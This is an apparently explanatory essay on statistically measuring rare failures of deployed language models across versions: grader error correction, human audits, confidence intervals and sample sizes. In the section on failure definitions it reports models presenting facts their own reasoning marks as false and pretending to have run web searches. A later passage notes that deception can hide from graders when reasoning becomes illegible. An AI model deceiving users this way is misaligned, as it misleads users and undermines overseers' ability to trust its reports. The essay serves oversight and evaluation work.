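# Measuring rare failures of deployed AI models across updates

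## Defining failures, exposure and versions

The failure rate of a deployed AI model is the number of times it does something unwanted, divided by the number of opportunities it had to do so. Most work on the subject concerns large language models, which run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models reply to text from users, and increasingly they also act as agents that run programs and edit files for them. Developers test the models before release and sample real conversations afterwards. Both kinds of measurement are difficult because failures are rare and the model, its settings and its users keep changing during the count. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems in use.

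A model that fails on average once in 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply by the model) will fail about 10,000 times in a billion turns. Tests before release are far smaller. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries every day. If a developer gives 5,000 ordinary prompts, once each, to the model that fails once in 100,000 turns, the expected number of failures is 0.05, and about 95% of such tests will show none.

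An expected count differs from the chance of seeing any failure at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. Such a model produces one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days pass without any. (Their footnote approximates this probability by the expected count, which works only when the expected count is well below 1.)

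### Failures and exposure

A failure is an output or action that meets a written definition of unwanted behaviour, and the measured rate depends heavily on how that definition is worded. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 categories of failure across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their category "fabricated facts" covers replies that present information as true although the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, indicates that it is not. A wrong date does not count if the reasoning contains no such sign. For GPT-5.4, they found 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 assistant turns. Per 100,000 turns, they also found 35.2 cases of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search, and 3.7 cases of unsafe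 assistance with self-harm.

A grader decides whether each output meets the definition of a failure. The grader may be a person, a classifier or another language model; Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking. Graders make mistakes, and these matter more as failures become rarer.

Exposure is the number of opportunities to fail, and it needs as careful a definition as failure does. Williams and colleagues counted ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and requests through the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A company that builds on the API cannot assume the published rates apply to its product, because requests like its own were not counted.

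### The prompt and the sampled answer

Chance affects both which prompt the model receives and how it answers. The prompt comes from traffic, meaning the requests that users actually send together with their conversation history. The model then samples its answer by assigning probabilities to the possible next words and drawing among them, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next.

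Angell and colleagues measured the second effect with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and with so many samples even a very low rate of false alarms would inflate the 74.0% figure, but it is hard to doubt that the share rose.

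Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the elicitation probability: the chance that one given prompt produces the failure when the model answers it once. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of prompt x, and D(x) for the share of traffic that consists of x. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over traffic:

r = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

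An average can hide very different models. Here are two invented ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that carry any risk | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Elicitation probability of those prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Failure rate per 100,000 turns | 1 | 1 |
| Expected failures in a billion turns | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate per 100,000 turns if all traffic came from the risky prompts | 10 | 50,000 |

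Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts from traffic and samples each one 1,000 times. The expected number of failures among the million answers is ten for either model. With model A, the tester will see close to ten. With model B, there is a 98% chance that the draw contains no risky prompt and the tester sees no failures; otherwise, the tester sees about 500. The last row of the table matters for any forecast because no change in users' habits can raise model A's rate more than tenfold, whereas model B's rate depends almost entirely on how often users send a very small group of prompts.

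### What "tail risk" refers to

The phrase "tail risk" has at least three meanings in this field, and a risk can easily fit one but not another. One meaning is a risk with a low average rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of its forecasting work, uses the phrase this way and defines "non-tail" risks as those that occur in at least 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. The failure rates of models A and B both meet that threshold.

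It can also refer to the riskiest prompt that a model meets. Jones and colleagues call the largest elicitation probability among n prompts the worst-query risk. Over a million turns this is 1 in 10,000 for model A and, almost certainly, 1 in 2 for model B. They define two further quantities:

- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it is zero for model A and 1 in 50,000 for model B.
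- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n prompts, each answered once, produces the failure. For 100,000 turns drawn at random from traffic it comes to about 63% for both models.

Failures also differ in the severity of their worst outcome. A model that reports a web search it never ran may leave a user too confident in a sum, while one that gives working instructions for a toxic gas can get people killed. Neither the failure rate nor the worst-query risk measures harm, so a developer has to account for severity separately, by defining categories narrowly enough that the failures in each are roughly comparable.

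### How the unit changes the figure

The rate of the same events depends on the unit used to count them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user figure is seven times the message figure because a user sends many messages in a week and is counted if just one shows these signs. These figures measure distress among users rather than the quality of the model's replies, but failure rates depend on the unit in the same way. The user and message figures for suicide can't be compared like this because the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

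A fault at Anthropic produced a much wider gap. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs, which degraded the replies. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too.

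The difference is larger for agent tasks. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, each a request to run a command, read a file or fetch a page. If each call has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure and a task takes 300 calls, about 300 in 100,000 tasks (0.3%) will contain a failure.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that turns fail independently. Consider a model that fails 10 times per 100,000 turns. Over 100,000 conversations of 20 turns each, or 2 million turns, the expected number of failures is 200. If turns fail independently, the probability that a conversation contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20, or 0.1998%. About 200 conversations therefore contain a failure, and nearly all of them contain only one.

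If the failures instead cluster, so that each affected conversation has ten bad replies out of twenty, the same 200 failures fall in only 20 conversations. The rate per turn is still 10 per 100,000, but the rate per conversation drops from about 200 per 100,000 to 20. Someone who counted affected conversations would call the second model ten times safer, although each affected user gets ten times as many bad replies.

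Real failures are probably closer to the second case. Earlier replies stay in the conversation history and shape later ones, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Multiplying a turn rate by 20 therefore gives only an upper limit on the conversation rate. Measuring the conversation rate itself requires grading whole conversations. Williams and colleagues' graders labelled only the final assistant turn, so their figures are turn rates and can't be converted to conversation rates.

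### Versions and updates

A version is one fixed combination of model weights (the numbers that training produces), system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, safety filters and serving software. An update is any change from one version to another, whether or not the developer announces it.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). The system layer includes the system prompt, safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, the rules that decide which model handles a request, and the computation allowed per reply. At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API may behave differently under the same name,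 or the provider may swap models mid-session.

A model's public name often stays the same across updates. A family name such as "GPT-5" refers to a product line, while a snapshot identifier refers to one fixed model. An alias is a name that stays the same when the provider changes the model behind it. For example, DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has put several successive models behind it. Of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, all offered dated or versioned identifiers, five documented a snapshot to which customers could pin their software, and two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to.

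A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, both under that name, on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations it had selected for difficulty. It scored the updated version at 92% compliance with its desired behaviour and the previous one at 27%. Because the conversations were chosen to be difficult, the scores are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Behaviour can also change without a change to the model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to Claude Code to make replies less wordy, found that in combination with other prompt changes it hurt coding quality, and withdrew it four days later. The three models that ran with the instruction kept the same names throughout.

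Outside testers have met the same problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional conversation, found that the same OpenAI model behaved very differently through the API and the chat interface, and that API results had changed markedly between mid-August and early October although the version name had not. The paper's conclusion that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" goes too far, because a result recorded with its date, interface and snapshot still describes one version, and a developer can measure how well it describes the next.

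### Changes in the model and changes in traffic

A process is stationary when its statistical properties, including the failure rate, do not change over time. There is little reason to expect this of deployed models, because an update changes the elicitation probabilities p(x) in the formula for r, and a shift in what users ask changes the shares D(x). We cannot tell from r alone which of them changed.

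Suppose a model fails 500 times per 100,000 turns on emotionally sensitive prompts and 5 times per 100,000 on everything else. If sensitive prompts make up 1% of traffic, the overall rate is about 10 per 100,000. Their share then doubles to 2%, perhaps because a new group of users adopts the product, and the overall rate rises to about 15 with no change to the model. The developer then ships an update that halves the failure rate on sensitive prompts, and the overall rate returns to about 10. Someone who compared only the first and last rates would miss both the change in traffic and the improvement in the model.

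The published rates have the same ambiguity, because each comes from a different model and a different stretch of traffic. Across GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured hateful content at 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 per 100,000 turns, and unsafe assistance with self-harm at 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. When they compared weekly rates for the three earlier releases, the median category varied more within a single deployment than between adjacent ones, but the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts and other settings during those deployments, so each named release was a series of versions, and the weekly variation cannot be attributed to traffic alone. Evaluators can separate the effects of model and traffic more cleanly by running the same prompts on the old and new versions, or old and new prompts on the same version.

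### The comparison with factory defects

Manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. They count defective parts per million and use statistical process control, which plots such counts over time, to tell ordinary variation from a real change in the process. Much of this applies to AI models, with turns in place of parts and versions in place of machine settings. The comparison is weakest in how failures are defined. An engineering drawing may call for a shaft 10 mm across, give or take 0.05 mm, and two inspectors with a good gauge will nearly always agree on whether a shaft passes. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The drawing also stays the same from one batch to the next, whereas OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as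 it refines its definitions. A measured failure rate can therefore fall because the definition changed, even if the model and its users did not.

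## Correcting for grader errors when failures are rare

Even if the definition of a failure never changes, the grader will mislabel some outputs. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags an output that really is a failure, and its specificity is the probability that it passes an output that is not. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that really are failures. It depends on how common failures are as well as on the grader, as the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes clear. With r for the true failure rate:

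positive predictive value = sensitivity × r / [sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)]

Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 turns we would expect:

| | Real failures | Other turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

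The grader labels 99.9% of turns correctly, yet only 9 of its 109 flags (about 8%) mark real failures. A developer who reported the raw flag rate would overstate the failure rate elevenfold.

Content moderators have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. False positives can inflate the estimate many times over, while missed violations can only lower it towards zero, so Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

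In very rare categories, a low flag rate means that the grader's false-positive rate is also low, because false positives cannot outnumber flags. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, so the false-positive rate was at most about 35 per 100,000 and the specificity was at least 99.96%, better than in the example above. But every one of those flags could still be false. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as outputs of fixed procedures that they validated but that may be imperfect.

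### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, we can work back from the share of turns it flags, q, to the true failure rate. Flags come either from real failures or from other turns:

q = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives q = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and therefore:

r = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

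Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the example, q is 0.0010899, the numerator is 0.0000899 and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing them gives the true rate of 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula breaks down when sensitivity equals the false-positive rate. The denominator is then zero, and the grader is no more likely to flag a failure than a non-failure.

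Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language models that judge whether answers are correct. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, and the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide are imprecise for a win rate near 50% and useless for a failure rate of 0.01%.

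### How errors in specificity carry through

The correction recovered the true rate in the example because we knew the specificity exactly. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12% while the model stays the same, the grader flags 129 turns per 100,000 instead of 109. An evaluator who still assumes a specificity of 99.9% will then calculate a corrected rate of 32 per 100,000, about three times the true rate of 10, even though the raw rate rose by only 18%.

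If the false-positive rate falls to 0.08% instead, the grader flags only 89 turns per 100,000. The evaluator subtracts the 100 false positives that the old specificity implies and gets a corrected rate of −12 per 100,000. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the grader flags a smaller share of turns than the assumed false-positive rate, either by chance or because the assumption is out of date. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. That is reasonable for a single published figure, but an evaluator who replaces negative weekly estimates with zero before averaging will overstate the failure rate.

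In practice the evaluator has to estimate specificity from outputs that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which for rare failures simplifies to a standard error of about:

√[ q(1 − q)/n + specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

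Here n is the number of turns the grader has labelled, m₀ the number of human-labelled non-failures, and m₁ the number of human-labelled failures. The contributions in the running example are very unequal.

| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Standard error it would cause alone, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns flagged | 1,000,000 graded turns | 3.7 |
| Specificity | 10,000 labelled non-failures | 35 |
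| Sensitivity | 50 labelled failures | 0.5 |

If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, a 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from well below zero to about 80 per 100,000, even after people have labelled 10,000 harmless turns to estimate the grader's specificity. They would have to label about 3 million to reduce the standard error from that estimate to 2 per 100,000.

Published calibration sets are far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used a bootstrap, which recalculates the corrected rate many times on randomly redrawn data. It redrew sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval reflected uncertainty in both. This is good practice, but three errors in 94 are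 compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and even 0.7% is 70 times the failure rate in our example.

The usual ways of calculating intervals also need care. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which uses a normal approximation, performs poorly. A bootstrap that resamples the calibration set fails if the set contains no false positives, because every resample then gives a specificity of exactly 100%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary error to the calibration counts. But with 1,000 harmless turns and no false positives, the imaginary error alone implies a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, ten times the failure rate we want to measure.

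### Two-stage human audits

An evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by having people check the flags. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the cheap grader on every turn.
2. Have people review a random share of the flagged turns and a separate random share of the unflagged ones.
3. Weight each reviewed turn by the number of turns it represents, and add the two groups together.

If the grader flags N₁ of N turns and passes N₀, and reviewers find x₁ failures among n₁ flagged turns and x₀ among n₀ unflagged ones, the estimated failure rate is:

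r = (N₁/N) × (x₁/n₁) + (N₀/N) × (x₀/n₀)

Suppose the grader flags 1,090 of a million turns, and people review 300 of the flags and find 25 real failures. At that rate, the flagged turns contain about 91 failures, or 9.1 per 100,000 turns overall, with a standard error of about 1.5. These 300 reviews are much more informative than the 10,000 labels in the previous calculation because they measure the positive predictive value directly, so the evaluator no longer needs a separate estimate of specificity.

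Errors among the unflagged turns are harder to correct for. About 10 failures are hidden among 998,910 turns, so if people review 5,000 of these turns, there is a 95% chance that they find none. If they do find one, it counts as about 200 failures, and the estimate jumps from 9 to 29 per 100,000. The estimate is right on average, but in any single audit it will probably be a little too low or far too high.

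Sensitivity is therefore harder to estimate than specificity. Nearly every turn is a non-failure and can be used to estimate the false positive rate, but estimating the rate of missed failures requires finding real failures that the grader did not flag. If reviewers find none in 5,000 unflagged turns, the 95% upper bound is still 60 missed failures per 100,000, which would mean the grader's sensitivity is only 13%. Reviewers would have to read about half a million randomly chosen turns to collect even 50 real failures.

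Evaluators can write or provoke failures and count how many the grader catches, but these tend to be kinds of failure that someone has already thought of. They can also run a different grader over the unflagged turns, though it may miss the same failures as the first. It is usually better to report the confirmed failures among flagged turns as an approximate lower limit, and to report the estimate of missed failures separately.

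Human reviewers' errors can also inflate the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless turns as a failure will find about five false failures among 5,000 unflagged turns, and after weighting, these add about 100 failures per 100,000 turns to the estimate. At least one more person should check every unflagged turn marked as a failure. Pinterest validates its language-model labels against the majority vote of three people. When its alerts fire, it also sends policy experts the flagged items that have the most weight in the estimate.

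Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a family of estimators, one of which is much like the weighted sum above. They used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled set. Over 1,000 random splits, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The best alternatives gave intervals of 27 to 30 points, with coverage close to the intended 90%. Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to failures that occur once in 10,000 turns. At such rates it matters more that people review flagged turns at a much higher rate than unflagged ones.

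Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or once the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Our example meets the first condition, because its false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate.

### When the model changes

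Williams and colleagues propose freezing the graders' prompts before a release and rerunning the same graders afterwards, so that changes to the graders cannot explain a gap between forecast and outcome. A frozen grader can still make different errors on a new model's outputs. If a new model writes more bluntly, for example, a grader that looks for hostility may flag more harmless replies. The grader's sensitivity can change too. Williams and colleagues also tested graders without access to the model's reasoning text. They warn that graders often rely on this text to detect deception and that future models may reason less legibly. The measured rate of deception would then fall even if the model deceived users as often as before.

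*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can fail badly when an evaluator carries it over from one model to another. Two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores were less wrong, putting Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The best method with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

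Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between models before sharing a correction. This check is sensible for common outcomes but misses the problem when failures are rare. In our example, a rise in the false-positive rate to 0.12% triples the corrected failure rate but lowers sensitivity + specificity − 1 only from 0.8990 to 0.8988.

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen on the grounds that it stays valid when the true failure rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates do not. They are right that positive predictive value lacks this property. Suppose an update halves the failure rate to 5 per 100,000. The grader flags about 104 turns instead of 109, and only 4.3% of them are real failures. An evaluator who reuses the old figure of 8.3% will infer 8.6 real failures among the flags instead of 4.5, and miss nearly all of the improvement. But an update can easily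 change the error rates as well, so I would not carry over either correction without new human labels. Reviewing a few hundred of the new version's flags costs little by comparison.

### When the grader changes

The grader is often a language model itself, and its provider may update it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same conference submissions by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus (183 papers) and by 53 points for Gemini (60 papers). Repeat runs changed the verdict on no more than five papers, so chance cannot explain the drop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge and gave 93% of research proposals the same single score. Both studies concern judgements of quality rather than rare failures, for which a shift of 0.02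 percentage points in the grader's false-positive rate would be enough to make the measured failure rate misleading.

One safeguard is to have the current grader regularly relabel a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, which *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls anchors. A change in the product cannot affect these outputs, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader. With 200 anchors, and one relabelled for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors relabelled a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

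Anchor sets of this kind are too small to measure grader error precisely enough when failures are rare. With 200 harmless anchors, we would expect 0.20 false flags at a false-positive rate of 0.10% and 0.24 at 0.12%, a difference too small to detect. Old anchors also can't show whether an unchanged grader is misgrading a new model's outputs, because they include none of those outputs.

When an evaluator deliberately replaces the grader, both graders should label a large sample of the same turns. Suppose that in a sample of 500,000 turns, the old grader flags 545 and the new one flags 645, with 445 turns flagged by both. People then review the 100 turns that only the old grader flagged and the 200 that only the new one flagged. If they find 2 real failures among the 100 and 3 among the 200, the new grader catches one more real failure than the old and raises 99 more false alarms. The raw flag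 rate will jump by 20 per 100,000 turns on the day of the switch, and the evaluator can restate the earlier figures so that nobody mistakes the jump for a worse model. This comparison does not reveal failures that both graders miss.

If the deployed model changes at the same time as the grader, the overlap sample should include outputs from both versions of the model, since the graders may disagree more on one version than on the other. Evaluators who use a hosted grader should have both graders score the sample as soon as the replacement is available, because they may lose access to the old one. During the essay-marking study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted access to one of the graders before the work was finished.

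## Estimating a failure rate from a sample of traffic

Even if every label is correct, a measured failure rate depends partly on which turns enter the sample. Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns and its developer grades 100,000 randomly chosen turns. Samples of this size will contain 10 failures on average, and about 98% of them will contain between 4 and 17. The developer could therefore count 6 failures one week and 14 the next even if the model had not changed.

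### The binomial model and its intervals

The standard model treats the sampled turns as independent trials, each of which fails with probability r. The prompts need not be equally risky, because a turn drawn at random from traffic fails with probability r overall, whatever the mix. The probability of exactly K failures among n turns is then binomial:

P(K) = n! / [K! (n − K)!] × r^K × (1 − r)^(n − K)

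When r is small and n is large, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected count, λ = nr:

P(K) = e^(−λ) × λ^K / K!

If a sample is expected to contain λ failures, the standard deviation of the count is √λ, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√λ. The error is about 10% with 100 expected failures and about 50% with 4, regardless of how many turns the sample contains.

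When failures are rare, many textbooks give the 95% interval for the expected count as K ± 1.96√K (the Wald interval), where K is the observed count. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the interval's coverage "chaotic" and described the usual textbook advice on when it is safe to use as misleading. If the expected count is 1, then 37% of samples contain no failures, and for those samples the formula gives an interval of zero width at zero. The interval therefore covers the true rate in only 63% of samples.

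Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, covers the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. If the sample contains K failures, the upper limit is the rate at which K or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which K or more would. The interval is usually longer than it needs to be, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length and for the larger sample needed to offset it.

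The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian alternative. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for the failure rate. Updating this prior on the data gives a Beta(K + ½, n − K + ½) posterior, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Brown and his co-authors recommended both this interval and Wilson's for small samples. The three methods give the following intervals for 100,000 graded turns.

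| Failures found | Wald, per 100,000 | Exact, per 100,000 | Jeffreys, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 81.8 to 121.1 |

With 100 or more observed failures, the choice of interval makes little difference. With fewer than about 10, the exact interval is safer to publish, because understating the upper limit on a dangerous failure's rate is a worse mistake than overstating it.

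The mean of the Jeffreys distribution is (K + ½)/(n + 1). Williams and colleagues use this estimate to calculate the ratio of two rates, because a count of zero would otherwise make the ratio infinite or undefined. It works well for that purpose, but when K is zero it depends only on n and is not a measurement of the failure rate. No failures in 200,000 turns gives an estimate of 0.25 per 100,000, and no failures in 700,000 gives 0.07. Two models with no observed failures would therefore appear to differ by a factor of 3.5 only because one sample was larger.

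Williams and colleagues found 3.7 cases of unsafe assistance with self-harm per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and they list about 700,000 conversations for that deployment. That is about 26 failures, with an exact interval of 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The rate of 5.0 for GPT-5.2 lies inside this interval, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

Reconstructing counts in this way is risky. The same paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 and a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremist content, but a single failure in 200,000 conversations would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. Either the denominator for that category was different, or the published rate is not the raw one. Developers could remove this ambiguity by publishing the number of failures and the number of graded turns next to each rate.

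### When the sample contains no failures

If a model fails with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent turns is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

r ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − r) ≈ −r when r is small

If a sample of n turns contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". To support an upper bound of 1 per 100,000, an evaluator needs 300,000 turns without a failure. The bound is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of the two-sided exact interval, which is about 3.7/n.

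The rule of three comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to unmonitored beds and has no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the rule, the risk of cardiac arrest could still be as high as 3%.

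A single failure raises the requirement considerably. The one-sided 95% bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so the evaluator would need about 474,000 or 630,000 turns to support the same bound of 1 per 100,000. A model can also be comfortably below the bound and still miss the target. If its true rate is 0.5 per 100,000, the chance of a clean sample of 300,000 turns is only 22%. (Acceptance plans, which a later section covers, take account of this risk.)

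The evaluator also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 per 100,000 and the evaluator starts again with fresh turns whenever a run of 300,000 contains a failure. Each run has a 5% chance of containing no failures, and the chance that at least one of five runs contains none is 23%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval can lose its stated coverage if the evaluator uses the data to decide when to stop. They use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any interval, at any sample size, misses the true value. An evaluator can check such a sequence after every turn and stop at any time.

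### Sample sizes for a single rate

The number of turns an evaluator needs depends on the purpose. The table gives three purposes: bounding the rate after a sample with no failures, which requires 3 expected failures; estimating the rate to within roughly half its value, which requires 16; and estimating it with a standard error of 10%, which requires 100.

| Failure rate | Per 100,000 | Clean turns for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Turns for a 95% interval of about ±50% | Turns for a standard error of 10% |
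|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 160,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 1.6 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 3 million | 16 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 30 million | 160 million | 1 billion |

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the 10 million in the third row as the reason direct sampling becomes too expensive for a model that is right 99.999% of the time. With OpenAI's 700,000 conversations, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can be estimated with a standard error of about 12% of the rate. At 1 in 100,000 the standard error rises to 38%, and at 1 in a million the most likely result is no failures at all. Importance sampling, which oversamples risky prompts and then corrects for the oversampling, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

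### Comparing two versions

After an update, the developer usually wants to know whether the new version fails more often than the old one. This takes many more turns because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is often smaller than either. For n turns from each version, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

The 1.96 limits the total chance of a false alarm, in either direction, to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. If the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the bracket is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.0001², so n = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 turns per version.

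| New rate, if the old rate is 10 per 100,000 | Turns needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 30 | 78,000 |
| 20 | 235,000 |
| 15 | 784,000 |
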